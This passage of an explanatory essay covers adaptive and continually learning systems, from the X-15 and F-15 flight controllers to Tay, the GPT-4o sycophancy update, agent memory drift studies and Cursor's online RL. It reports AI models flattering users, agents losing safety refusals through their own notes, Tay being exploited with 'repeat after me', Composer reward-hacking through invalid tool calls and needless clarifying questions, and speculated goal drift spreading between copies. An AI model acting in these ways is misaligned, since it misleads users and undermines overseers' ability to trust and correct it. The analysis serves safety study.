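Across 65 flights, the system had several advantages. NASA considered it better than the fixed-gain systems for flights that left the atmosphere, because it damped the aircraft's motions earlier during re-entry. Its designers did not need accurate knowledge of the aircraft's aerodynamics beforehand. It also kept the aircraft's handling unchanged when engineers coated one side of the tail with half an inch of experimental heat-shield material.

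But the method worked only if the circuit that set the gain could detect the oscillation. The gain rose to its maximum at high altitude and could be too high when the X-15 descended into denser air. Slack in the control linkage hid the resulting instability until a disturbance was large enough to take up the slack, and then the controls shook. Engineers reduced this problem before the first flight, but the gain still sometimes exceeded the safe level in the air. On two flights, large pilot commands overloaded the electronics and masked the oscillation, so the gain rose further and the pilot briefly lost control of roll.

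On 15 November 1967, Major Michael Adams flew the X-15-3 on a mission to about 250,000 feet. *The Human Factors of an Early Space Accident*, by Barshi, Statler and Orr, gives the times of the main events. One minute after launch, the motor of a wing-tip experiment began to arc. The motor, which had never run on a high-altitude flight, disturbed the aircraft's electrical system for nearly three minutes. Adams reported warning lights and then the loss of the dampers that steadied pitch and roll, but ground control kept telling him the flight looked good. The aircraft slowly turned sideways, and at 10:34:01 he reported he was in a spin.

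After three turns, the aircraft came out of the spin and into an upside-down dive. Seven seconds later, the MH-96 began driving the control surfaces back and forth at their maximum rate, 26 degrees a second. The aircraft started to break up 17 seconds after that, and Adams was killed.

Barshi and colleagues conclude that the loads from this oscillation destroyed the aircraft, so the MH-96 was directly involved in the final seconds, but they do not blame it for starting the accident. They name two causes: managers had not required tests of the experiment's equipment under flight conditions, and neither the aircraft's design nor ground control had warned Adams of the possible control problems and false data. They list the MH-96's known tendency to oscillate near maximum gain as a contributing factor.

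Barshi and colleagues think the oscillation would probably not have happened if Adams had switched off the MH-96 when he took manual control, as he was supposed to. They also think he would very likely have survived if ground control had ended the mission at the first clear signs of trouble. The rapid descent is a plausible reason for the oscillation. Dydek and colleagues put the end of the spin at 118,000 feet and the breakup at about 65,000 feet, where the air is more than ten times as dense. A gain suited to the thinner air would have been much too high by then.

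Dydek and colleagues give the MH-96 a larger role, but their evidence is weaker. They had no flight recordings, so they reconstructed the events from the radio transcript and tested an explanation in a computer simulation. They assumed that the electrical fault had reduced one control surface's effectiveness by 80%. The simulated aircraft then drifted off its heading, spun, dived and oscillated, much as the real one had. However, a planned wing-rocking manoeuvre stayed within limits in the simulation but had gone too far on the real flight, and the simulated aircraft, unlike the real one, never recovered from its spin. The simulation shows only that this fault could have produced most of the sequence. In *Adaptive Control and the NASA X-15-3 Flight Revisited* (2010), they wrote only that the interplay between controller and aircraft "might have led to" the crash.

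When Dydek and colleagues replaced the MH-96 with their own controller, the simulated X-15 completed its flight despite the same fault. They concluded that every X-15 flight would have been safe with modern controllers. This conclusion goes beyond their evidence, because they had designed the new controller to handle a loss of control effectiveness, and the simulation left out the confusing instruments and false reassurance that Adams faced.

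*A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident* (Dennehy, Orr and colleagues, 2014) describes the accident as the only one in aerospace to have killed a crew member on a vehicle with adaptive flight control. Few such vehicles have carried people, so a single fatal accident is little evidence of how dangerous they are. The accident is more useful for showing how faults combine. According to NASA (2015), people had considered the oscillation harmless when they looked at the flight control system alone. Orr said that designers who relied only on simulation might have missed the problem. His team found it with describing-function analysis, a mathematical method from the early twentieth century for predicting when a control system will oscillate.

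NASA applied these lessons to the autopilot of its Space Launch System rocket, which adds a simple adaptive part to a fixed controller. The adaptive part strengthens the controller's response when the rocket strays too far from its intended attitude and weakens it when unwanted oscillations appear. In 2013, NASA tested the software on an F/A-18 jet, which flew more than 100 trajectories imitating the rocket's.

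### Neural networks that learned aboard an F-15

In the 2000s, NASA let a neural network learn aboard a modified F-15 fighter. The aim was to keep an aircraft controllable after unforeseen damage. The flight computer compared the aircraft's actual motion with the motion its designers wanted, and the network changed its weights in flight to reduce the difference, without needing to identify what had broken.

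NASA simulated the damage through the flight control system. In one test, it froze one of the two stabilators, the movable tail surfaces that control both pitch and roll. A command to raise the nose then has only half its usual effect and also makes the aircraft roll. In another test, engineers altered the control of the canards, small wings near the nose, to make the aircraft less stable. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes, in *Flight Test Results from the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Project*, describe formation flights with a frozen stabilator, which are demanding because the pilot has to make constant small corrections to hold position.

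The project also limited the effects of any mistake by the network. A NASA fact sheet describes a plan to test the software on a ground rig and then fly it only within a restricted range of flight conditions. The system could disengage the learning controller for safety, which made it an early example of a runtime monitor.

According to Bosworth, the weights moved in the right direction, and real turbulence and sensor noise did not harm the learning. Safety disengagements happened only after very aggressive pilot inputs. These results are encouraging because a persistent disturbance is what drives the gain upwards in the robot example. But short test flights cannot rule out a slow drift. One test was also easier than planned, because the real aircraft was more stable than the computer model and the simulated loss of stability had less effect than NASA had predicted.

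With the stabilator frozen and the network adapting, the aircraft tended towards pilot-induced oscillation, in which the pilot's mistimed corrections make the swings larger. Bosworth describes an interaction between the pilot's adaptation and the system's. A pilot who feels a sluggish response pulls harder, while the network is also learning to strengthen the response. Each correction may be sensible on its own, but together they can overcorrect. NASA began work on an improved network.

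A test with a simulated pilot who never adapts could miss this kind of failure, and so could a similar test of a household robot. If the owner learns to walk around the robot while the robot learns to move out of the owner's way, they may keep stepping into each other's path, even though each would have adapted well to a partner who didn't change.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation rules

The FAA released its roadmap in August 2024, according to Pham (2024) in *FAA Roadmap on Artificial Intelligence Safety*. The roadmap explains how the agency plans to approach the problem but does not set binding rules. The FAA expects its existing regulations for aircraft systems to be adequate for "learned" AI, which stays fixed in operation, although engineers will need new methods to show that a neural network complies. The roadmap also allows gated updates trained on data from aircraft in service,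 but the FAA acknowledges that safety assurance takes time, which limits how often manufacturers can release them.

For "learning" AI, which would include the F-15's network, the FAA accepts that nobody can qualify each version separately. Either the safety case would have to cover the learning itself, or the aircraft would need continuing safety checks during operation. The FAA treats this as a research topic and says it may require new regulations, such as rules requiring active monitoring or repeated certification. The proofs used in adaptive control can provide evidence about the learning itself, but they are easiest to apply to controllers with a few adjustable settings and well-understood physics.

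The agency wants to gain experience with AI in experimental aircraft and small drones, where mistakes do less harm, before it considers AI for more critical functions in passenger aircraft. This approach makes sense for learning systems too, although good results in a small drone would not prove that the same learning rule is stable in an airliner with slower controls.

In Europe, EASA's guidance for Level 1 and 2 machine learning covers models that are frozen when EASA approves them, but not models that keep learning in operation. The standards bodies SAE and EUROCAE have been working on joint guidance for developing AI in aviation, and Pham's timeline from September 2024 lists a first draft. The FAA plans to use such industry standards as they are completed. Meanwhile, it is working out requirements for AI in aircraft with individual companies, one project at a time.

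## Drift: what language systems pick up from the people who use them

The adaptive controllers aboard the X-15 and the F-15 learned from physical measurements. A language system that learns in use learns largely from people, through what they write, how they rate its answers and which of its actions they accept. No known equation predicts how this learning will change the system's behaviour, so its maker can't calculate a safe limit in advance the way an engineer can for the gain of the robot with the tray.

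Drift is a lasting change in a deployed system's behaviour, caused by its use, away from what its maker tested and intended. The household robot could drift in three ways. First, feedback might reward the wrong thing. If its owner gives it a thumbs-up whenever the floor looks clear, it might learn to push toys under the sofa. Second, someone might steer it deliberately, such as a teenager who teaches it to block a sister's bedroom door. Third, the robot might draw a bad conclusion from harmless experience and store it. After pushing open fifty gates without trouble, it could note that gates are safe to push, and then push the one that keeps a toddler off the stairs. Better ratings would help with the toys but not with the gate, because the robot reached that conclusion without any ratings.

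### Tay

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a young American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. Its website said that "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", according to IBTimes UK's *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour and talks about what went wrong*. On launch day, Fortune (2016) reported that Microsoft had trained the bot on anonymised public data, and that Tay would also record its conversations to tailor its speech to particular people.

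Within hours, Tay was repeating racial and political abuse and then producing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took the bot offline less than a day after launch. Vanian's *Microsoft Says It's Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016) reported that Peter Lee, the company's head of research, apologised that Friday. Lee wrote that Microsoft had prepared for many kinds of abuse but had made "a critical oversight for this specific attack". A spokesperson told eWeek that some users had coordinated to abuse Tay's commenting skills. The Johns Hopkins News-Letter's *Microsoft creates human-like chatbot* (2016) describes one method: users tweeted "repeat after me" at the bot, and it posted whatever came next.

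Microsoft's chatbot Tay is weaker evidence of the danger of learning from the public than its reputation as the standard warning suggests. Some of its tweets repeated sentences on request, which takes no learning. A bot that could not learn would have posted the same tweets if it had the same repeat function, and Microsoft could have prevented them by removing that function. The abuse that Tay composed itself is more relevant because it may have come from lessons kept from earlier conversations. But it may also have come from copying the tone of the current conversation, which any chatbot can do within one session. The episode clearly shows how little time a maker has to respond. Hostile users found the weakness and exploited it in public within hours, so a weekly check of what the bot had learned would have come too late.

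Microsoft already ran a similar bot in China, Xiaoice, which had talked with 15 million people on the social network Weibo, according to Fortune. That experience didn't prepare the company for Tay's users on Twitter.

Microsoft took Tay offline instead of trying to remove particular lessons while it was running. Engineers then stopped the racist and sexist remarks, according to The Johns Hopkins News-Letter. On 30 March, Microsoft accidentally put Tay back on Twitter during testing, and it posted drug-related tweets before the company shut it down again, according to Wikipedia's *Tay (chatbot)*. Blocking the faults already seen evidently did not make the bot fit for the public.

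### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and the new version was sycophantic: it told users what they wanted to hear. No attack was involved. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

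OpenAI trains such updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, several reward signals score them on qualities such as correctness, helpfulness and safety, and training makes high-scoring kinds of answer more likely. The April update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that users give in ChatGPT. These ratings are often useful, because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users also tend to approve of answers that agree with them. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

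The update also changed how the model used memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial when OpenAI considered it alone. A small calculation shows how changes like these can do harm only in combination. Suppose the main signal scores an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while user ratings score the honest answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If ratings make up 20% of the total reward, the honest answer wins:

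honest: 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.74

flattering: 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.66

Suppose two separate changes each raise the share of the ratings by ten percentage points. With either change alone, the share is 30% and honesty still scores higher than flattery, 0.71 to 0.69, so a developer who tested each change separately would approve both. With both changes, the share is 40% and flattery scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68.

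These numbers are invented, and OpenAI published no figures for how much each change contributed. It called its explanation an early assessment and said that a user's stored memories sometimes made the flattery worse, although it had no evidence that memory did so broadly.

Before releasing the update, OpenAI ran automated evaluations, had experts talk to the model, and gave the new version to a small group of users in an A/B test, which compares how two groups respond to two versions. The automated evaluations generally looked good, but none of those used in release decisions measured sycophancy. The safety tests that could block a release focused mostly on harm by malicious users. The A/B test suggested that people liked the new model.

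The A/B test was a weak check on this fault because its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of data that had helped to train the model. If a model has learned to win approval by flattery, the flattery will look like an improvement in a test that counts approval. Only the expert testers noticed anything, and some said that the model "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had to choose between their impressions and the good test results, and it released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

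The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished on Friday. By Sunday, OpenAI could see from early use and user feedback that the model was misbehaving. Late that night, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before each conversation. This reduced much of the harm. On Monday, OpenAI began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

This was a gated update, which the argument for locking permits. Premise 3 of that argument is that a tested version is safe to act, but a test gives evidence only about the behaviour it measures. The gate failed because GPT-4o passed its tests without anyone measuring the behaviour that changed.

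The gate still made the repair much easier. Everyone had the same model, so complaints from different users pointed to the same fault, and OpenAI had an intact earlier version to go back to. But a gated release also spreads a fault to every user within two days.

OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests and to let behavioural problems block a release, even when the only evidence is an expert's impression and the A/B test looks good. It also planned a trial phase for volunteers. The sycophancy tests address a known fault, but the other measures matter more for drift in general because they let people stop a release when something seems wrong that no test covers.

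### What agents learn from their own records

Ratings can mislead an agent even if nobody retrains it. *Your Agent May Misevolve* reports an experiment in which agents received a memory of their actions in earlier tasks and how users had rated them. The researchers wrote 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance in which the remembered successes suggested a shortcut that was wrong for the new request. In one medical case, the history favoured reassurance, and an agent told a user who had been shot to take deep breaths.

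Across seven models, the agents took the harmful shortcut in 71.8% of cases on average with the memory, and never without it. GPT-5 had the lowest rate and Gemini 2.5 Pro the highest, so general ability did not reliably protect against the effect. The researchers designed the histories to mislead, and real records would contain fewer misleading entries, so the 71.8% is not an estimate of how often a working agent would go wrong.

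A second experiment let the misleading history arise by itself. A customer-service agent dealt with simulated users for 100 rounds, and the researchers gave it ten test requests after every ten rounds. Its behaviour stayed stable until round 60 and then suddenly got much worse. According to the logs, the agent had granted an unjustified refund between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating for it. From then on, its memory linked refunds with high ratings. The experiment tested only one agent, with ten requests at a time, so it can't show how common such collapses are, but it does show that one incident can be enough to cause one.

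The most worrying results involve agents that had no bad feedback and met no hostile users. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a coding agent that spent three rounds fixing ordinary software faults and wrote down strategies that had worked. With these notes, its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% to 54.4%, and the share of requests for which it produced working harmful code rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. It neither refused nor produced working harmful code for the remaining quarter of requests, so the fall in refusals overstates the immediate danger.

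Zhao, Zhang and colleagues tested this more thoroughly in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026). They let agents built on seven models collect notes from harmless tasks only, either on websites or in simulated homes. The models' weights did not change. For each new task, an agent retrieved the three most relevant notes and read them along with its instructions. The researchers then gave the agents harmful instructions and measured how many they carried out. With notes from a fixed set of past tasks, all seven models did worse on all three safety tests.

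Any long prompt might distract a model from its safety training, so Zhao and colleagues tested this with five of the models in an experiment where the agents kept adding to their notes. The researchers removed the notes and lengthened the general instructions by the same amount. The table shows the percentage of harmful household instructions each agent carried out without notes, and how many percentage points the notes or the extra text added.

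| Model | Without notes (%) | Change with notes from harmless tasks | Change with extra text of equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 21.2 | +6.7 | +2.2 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 30.1 | +6.7 | −3.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 24.5 | +7.8 | 0.0 |
| Qwen3-235B | 25.3 | +2.6 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 15.6 | +8.9 | +0.4 |

The extra text lowered Claude's rate by 3.3 points, so a change of two or three points in this test is weak evidence, and the rise for Qwen3-235B is too small to show much by itself. The web results are clearer because the notes raised the rate by 5 to 16 points, while the extra text raised it by at most 3. Most of the change there therefore came from the content of the notes.

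To find out why harmless notes led to unsafe behavior, the researchers read cases in which an agent had acted safely without notes and unsafely with them. Most of the notes described how to get a task done, and hardly any described when to stop. A note about lighting a stove helps an agent cook, but also makes it more likely to follow an instruction that involves starting a fire. In the household tests, however, the agents' earlier safety had been partly due to incompetence. In between 18% and 39% of the failures there, the agent had learned the correct command format from the notes and could now complete harmful tasks that it had previously bungled.

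Zhao and colleagues also found that retrieving more notes at once made the agents less safe. Safety kept declining through a longer run of more than 800 steps. All the experiments used simulations and models that were at least one generation old by late 2026, and another language model graded most of the results. Nobody has shown the same decline in a robot in a real home. But a memory that records successful chores is an obvious feature for such a robot, and the experiments suggest that its maker should test it with the memory full as well as empty.

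*Your Agent May Misevolve* measured drift through weights in models that set themselves coding problems and trained on their own attempts. It tested their safety every 10 steps for 200 steps and found a gradual decline, even though the training data contained nothing explicitly harmful. A maker who tests at intervals has a fair chance of noticing a gradual decline, but the refund habit appeared between two tests, and an agent can do a lot of damage before the next one.

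An agent can also make mistakes by reusing a tool it saved from an earlier job. In one demonstration, an agent wrote a program that removed a fixed list of personal details, such as names and phone numbers, from customer records. The agent later used the program on medical records, where it left in ages and postcodes, which can be enough to identify a patient. The program was adequate for the first job, but nothing prompted the agent to check whether it suited the second.

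Simple remedies help only partly. When the researchers told the agents to treat their memories as references and to decide each case independently, the coding agent's refusals rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, still far below the original 99.4%, and the harmful shortcuts fell from 71.8% to 51.4%. If the system uses a memory store, its maker can restore the original model by deleting the notes, but this also removes what the system learned about the job.

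### Three routes to changed goals

The experiments measure changes in behaviour. A series of posts published in 2026 on LessWrong, an online forum about AI and reasoning, considers whether continual learning could also change a language model's goals. The third post, *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?*, describes three ways this could happen. According to the post, all three would probably be much more dangerous when a system's updates have no limit and people can't read them, as with most changes to weights.

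The first route to drift is that the developer loses control over the training data. Before release, a developer can remove training tasks that reward bad behaviour and add examples of good behaviour. After release, the data comes from whatever job the system does, and the system is trained to succeed at that job. The post compares this to how work can change people. Someone whose firm rewards billable hours may become less honest about their time, and a salesperson may become better at manipulating people.

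This route has the most evidence. GPT-4o became sycophantic when user approval gained influence over its training, even though a developer was supervising. The self-training models and the note-taking agents became less safe after learning from data that nobody had chosen with safety in mind. None of this proves that any system's goals changed. An agent that refuses less often may have the same goals as before but give more weight to the examples in its context.

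In the second route, the system reflects on its values and saves its conclusions. An agent may notice that two of its goals conflict, such as being helpful and being harmless, and rank one above the other. It may also replace many particular values with one general principle, which the post calls value systematization. The post's main example is a person who starts with ordinary moral intuitions and becomes a utilitarian, caring above all about maximising welfare. That might lead the person to care about animals or, in an extreme version, to believe that killing everyone is justified because it ends suffering.

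A new belief about the world can have a similar effect. The philosopher Derek Parfit concluded that personal identity is nothing more than psychological continuity. He then argued that it makes no sense to care greatly about one's own future while being indifferent to other people's. A language model could change its view in a comparable way, with consequences that its developer did not foresee. An agent with a memory store can save such a conclusion and act on it the next day.

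This route is conjecture, since none of the experiments described above shows an agent revising its main goals through reflection and keeping the new ones. The fourth post, *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, takes seriously the counterarguments that agents may reflect only on their methods and that their original training may give them values good enough to survive reflection. It proposes experiments to test these possibilities. In one, researchers would train a model to pursue different goals in different settings, then put it in a setting that calls for both and observe how it resolves the conflict.

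Researchers disagree about the likely result. In a small survey in the fifth post, *Perspectives on continual learning*, eight of nine respondents expected language models that learn continually to reflect on their goals, but only three of seven expected this to cause significant goal drift in the first such systems capable of transforming the economy. The post describes the survey as fairly low-effort, and its respondents had read an earlier draft of the series, so the numbers are useful mainly as a sign of this disagreement.

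The third route is the spread of goals between copies of a model. If many copies share one memory store, a goal that one writes there can influence the rest. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, argues that some goals would spread better than others. A copy whose goal is long-term influence has a reason to pass that goal on to future copies, unlike one whose only goal is to finish its task. Shared memory could therefore favour the most dangerous goals. The routes could also combine if an agent picked up a bad tendency at work, turned it into a general goal through reflection and then passed it on.

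Parts of this have already happened. The third post cites reports of chatbot personas that persuaded users to post "seed prompts" online, which other people could then use to call up the same persona. Humans did the copying in that case, but *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a research survey published in October, lists one study in which unsafe practices passed from one agent to another in a live setting, and another in which false memories spread through a group of agents. So there is evidence that habits and errors can spread. Mallen's further claim, that goals involving influence would spread best, has not been tested directly.

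Readable memory does not remove this risk, and in one respect makes it worse, because an agent that keeps everything it has learned in text files could copy those files and start new agents with them, without access to the model's weights. The series still recommends text because people can search, edit and delete it.

### How continual learning could help alignment

The third post also argues that continual learning could make AI systems easier to align with what people want. An agent with a detailed memory of its past actions could explain them better, if it is honest. At present, a model asked about an earlier answer may no longer have access to the reasoning behind it.

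Memories in plain language would also let overseers read what an agent has concluded over several months, as well as what it is doing now. In the experiments by Zhao and colleagues, however, every note in the agents' memories was harmless by itself, so a monitor that checked notes one at a time for dangerous content would have found nothing wrong. It would have had to predict how the whole collection would affect the agent's responses to requests it had not yet received.

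The most ambitious hope is that developers could correct a deployed agent as soon as it handles a new situation badly, and that the correction would last. One respondent to the survey suggested putting labelled examples of good and bad behaviour into an agent's memory. But *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* concedes that a method that teaches skills well may not teach values as well.

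Early results support that caution. *Your Agent May Misevolve* describes a model that received a short course of safety training after it had trained on its own coding problems. Its share of safe answers rose only from 59.5% to 62.75%, still below its original level. Zhao and colleagues had more success with memory. Letting agents store records of refusing harmful tasks alongside their ordinary notes largely prevented the rise in harmful actions. But the same agents then completed fewer harmless tasks, because they had also learned to refuse requests they should have carried out.

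## What a locked system loses as the world changes

A locked system can't pick up bad habits from its users, but its performance can still decline as conditions change. Suppose the household robot tidied well in January. By December, the family has bought a thicker carpet, the robot's wheels have worn smooth and a baby has started to crawl. The robot's weights are the same as when it passed its tests, but distribution shift has made those tests a poorer guide to how it will behave.

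Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi's *Position* (2026), a paper for the machine-learning conference ICML, uses this problem to make a general case against locking. It argues that many systems trained by reinforcement learning should never stop learning, and that keeping them fixed isn't even the safer choice.

### The case for never stopping

Behdin and colleagues name four sources of change after release. A system's own actions can change its surroundings, as when a recommendation service gradually shifts its users' tastes. They also change for outside reasons, as parts wear out, seasons pass and markets move. People's goals change too, so a robot that used to clean as fast as possible may have to prioritize quiet after a baby arrives. Finally, any system will eventually encounter something its training didn't include, because the world is more complicated than the system can represent. These new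 situations include rare disasters that the system has wrongly learned to treat as impossible.

The argument applies under a condition called measurable deployment. The system must be too limited to find the best behaviour during training, and it must still receive a reward signal in use. A program that plays perfect checkers doesn't qualify, because it has nothing left to learn. Code-completion tools meet the condition, since programmers accept or reject each suggestion. In such cases, some other behaviour would score better than the one the maker froze, and the reward signal could help the system find it.

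A small simulation shows how a system can fall behind when it stops learning. A program has to swing a rod upright and balance it while the hinge gradually rusts. One version keeps learning, while the other runs a fixed copy of the learner that is replaced with a fresh copy every 30,000 steps. The later copies do as well as the learner when the hinge doesn't rust, but they fall behind when it does, because a policy learned on a loose hinge doesn't push hard enough on a stiff one. The experiment tried only one interval between copies, so it can't show how much of the gap would close if the copies were replaced more often.

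Behdin and colleagues then turn from performance to safety, arguing that fixed policies are "not a viably safer alternative" because they either degrade unsafely or need people to intervene, and both carry risks. This part of their argument is weaker than the rest. A system can raise its average reward and still cause more serious accidents, so evidence that learning improves performance doesn't show that it prevents injuries. They also cite the large literature on safe reinforcement learning, but researchers wrote much of it because learning by trial and error can be dangerous. And they advise makers to keep a fallback policy ready in case the learning system goes wrong, which makes sense only if a tested policy is sometimes safer than one that is still learning.

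They also concede that periodic retraining counts as continual learning under their formal definition, but they object to having people outside the system decide when to retrain it. So even if locked systems perform worse over time, it doesn't follow that they must learn in use, because their makers could update them instead.

### How fixed models decay

There is good evidence that models' predictions get worse with age, though some models' do not. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, tested four common types of model on 32 datasets about weather, flight delays, hospital waiting times and share prices. In thousands of simulated deployments, they trained a model on one year of data and checked its predictions at a random later date. Predictions got worse with age in 91% of the 128 pairs of model and dataset. The researchers had deliberately chosen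 data without abrupt changes, so users would have had little warning.

Some models stayed accurate for years. On one dataset, a neural network worked well for a year, then deteriorated sharply, while a simpler linear model remained accurate. The 91% figure is therefore a poor forecast for any particular product. *High Time for Pathology AI*, a review of AI for examining tissue samples, makes this point about clinical tools and treats decay as a risk that departments should monitor.

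*AI Gone Astray* (2022) describes a model that researchers built to imitate a commercial one that predicts sepsis, a deadly but treatable condition. Over a decade, the model's AUC fell from 0.729 to 0.525. AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who develops sepsis than to one who doesn't, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

More recently, *Validation is not enough* (Kopanitsa, 2026) followed four AI systems that doctors were using in a large healthcare organisation, while nobody changed the systems' settings. None of them reliably kept the performance it had shown before deployment. Calibration often slipped first, so that a predicted risk of 20%, for example, no longer meant that about 20 in 100 such patients would fall ill. The decline was more closely associated with missing inputs and late data than with changes in the patients.

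If a laboratory starts sending its results two hours late, engineers can repair the data feed. A system that learned in use might instead adapt to the fault, then do worse once engineers fixed it. *High Time for Pathology AI* recommends investigating the cause before any retraining. Kopanitsa also found that confirmed outcomes reached the monitoring system late, so a system that learned from them would react late too. Missing and delayed inputs gave an earlier warning, and people can track those without letting the system learn.

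Makers can also take steps before release to slow the decay. *Adversarial Drift-Aware Predictive Transfer* (2026) describes a way of training clinical models to withstand later changes. On records from a different hospital system, a model trained this way lost 2.64% of its performance in two years, compared with 11.5% for a model trained on a single year's data.

### How often a model needs updating

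Researchers can test whether a model has to learn all the time or only needs regular updates. *Optimising Retraining Frequency for a Paediatric Emergency Department Admission Prediction Model* (Williams, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) uses records of 409,307 visits to Perth Children's Hospital in Australia. Its model estimates each child's chance of admission from information available on arrival. The sum of these chances forecasts how many beds the hospital will need that day. The researchers replayed five years of records in order and compared ten schedules, including one with no retraining. The table shows six.

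| Retraining schedule | Average error (beds per day) |
|---|---|
| Weekly | 2.57 |
| Monthly | 2.73 |
| Every three months | 3.69 |
| Yearly | 4.08 |
| Every three years | 5.86 |
| Never | 7.69 |

By 2024, the model without retraining predicted too few admissions and was wrong by 10.6 beds a day, more than a quarter of the roughly 38 children the hospital admitted daily. The model retrained weekly was wrong by 1.8. Over the five years, monthly retraining was not significantly worse than weekly and took a quarter of the computing. A hospital could retrain monthly, use the weeks between versions to test the next one, and lose little accuracy.

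The simulation also shows that a hospital could easily miss the decay by tracking only AUC. The unchanged model's AUC fell only from 0.852 to 0.799, while its daily bed error nearly quadrupled.

In a similar study, *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, an unchanged model had an average AUC of 0.875 over six years. Half-yearly retraining raised it to 0.893 and quarterly retraining to 0.892, so updating twice as often did not improve AUC further.

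How often a maker should update depends on how fast the world changes and how risky it is to learn in use. Suppose the household robot fails in 1 of 1,000 tasks when its training is up to date, and each month of change adds 0.1 failures per 1,000. If the maker releases a version every *T* months, after *L* months of testing, the robot's training is on average *L* + *T*/2 months old. With one month of testing, the extra failures per 1,000 tasks are:

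yearly releases: 0.1 × (1 + 6) = 0.7

monthly releases: 0.1 × (1 + 0.5) = 0.15

Now suppose a robot that learns in use keeps up with every change, but its untested lessons cause 0.2 extra failures per 1,000 tasks. This robot is safer than one with yearly releases and less safe than one with monthly releases. The two approaches are equally safe when releases come every two months. To make this comparison, the maker would have to know the rate of extra failures, which is hard to measure when every robot learns something different. Decay can also be sudden, as with the neural network that failed after a year, so a maker needs to monitor its robots between releases.

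Updates can fail too. *Emerging algorithmic bias* describes three models of surgical risk, followed from 2014 to 2023, that researchers recalibrated when monitoring detected a problem. Recalibration kept the predicted probabilities reliable but restored accuracy in only one model. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) reports that retrained sepsis models outperformed fixed ones in simulations, but that repeated updates may raise the number of false alarms while the AUC looks stable. This could happen if a false alarm led a doctor to record the illness and the next version was trained on that record.

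Vela and colleagues call the decision about retraining a "choice between two evils", because a maker must either skip it and accept that performance will decline, or automate it and be liable for whatever goes wrong. According to *Beyond Model Development in Healthcare AI*, the evidence for automated retraining in healthcare comes largely from past records and simulations. The Perth results are of this kind, so monthly updates might be harder to manage in a live hospital than they look.

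### Cursor's coding tools

Online services provide the best evidence that rapid learning can work commercially. Cursor makes a code editor whose Tab feature predicts a programmer's next action. Tab handles over 400 million requests a day, according to *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025). Cursor gives users a new version, records which suggestions they accept and uses those records to calculate the next update. Each round takes 1.5 to 2 hours. The speed matters because the training method needs data from the current version, so Cursor has to collect new data after each update.

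Jain explains the reward with a simplified example. Tab gets 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, the expected reward for making a suggestion is:

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

Tab therefore does best by making no suggestion when the chance of acceptance is below 25%. The new model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate. For the same number of requests, users would have accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01), so most of the gain came from interrupting them less often with suggestions they didn't want.

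Cursor later applied the approach to Composer, an agent that edits code and runs commands. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes a cycle that takes about five hours. Cursor collects billions of tokens of user interactions, turns them into rewards, adjusts the weights and runs a set of tests, then deploys the new version if the results are good. In an A/B test of these updates, Composer's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

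Composer also learned to raise its reward without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor had been discarding training examples in which Composer made an invalid request to a tool, such as a program that reads files. Composer learned to make an invalid request when it was likely to fail at a task, because it then avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid requests as failures.

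In another case, Composer began to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, since it received no penalty for code it hadn't written. Its rate of editing would have collapsed if Cursor hadn't noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward. As with Tab, doing nothing scored zero, which was better than any action with a negative expected reward. Cursor wanted Tab to hold back in this way, but Composer held back too much. A household robot that loses points for breakages could likewise learn to leave every awkward object on the floor.

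Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking harder to get away with, because real users notice when a model isn't helping them. That is true of faults users can see quickly, but a programmer may accept code with a security hole and not discover it for months, after training has already counted the code as a success. Even without hidden faults, acceptance can be a poor guide to quality. GitHub's *The road to better completions* reports that focusing heavily on acceptance rates could favour many short, simple suggestions in its Copilot coding assistant.

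Neither Cursor product shows that a system has to learn without a gate. Cursor tests new versions of Composer before users get them, so Composer is an example of very fast gated updating. Jain's account of Tab mentions no such tests, but it compares the new model only with its predecessor, so it can't show that a two-hour cycle works better than a daily one.

### Lyft's driver matching

Lyft, a ride-hailing company, has a system that learns even faster. Every few seconds it matches waiting riders with available drivers. The nearest driver isn't always the best choice, because each trip also moves a driver to a place where the next fare may be easier or harder to find. Azagirre, Balwally and colleagues (2023), in *A Better Match for Drivers and Riders*, describe an algorithm that estimates *V*(*s*), the amount an available driver at a given place and time can expect to earn over the next few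 hours. In its basic form, the algorithm updates the estimate after a match like this:

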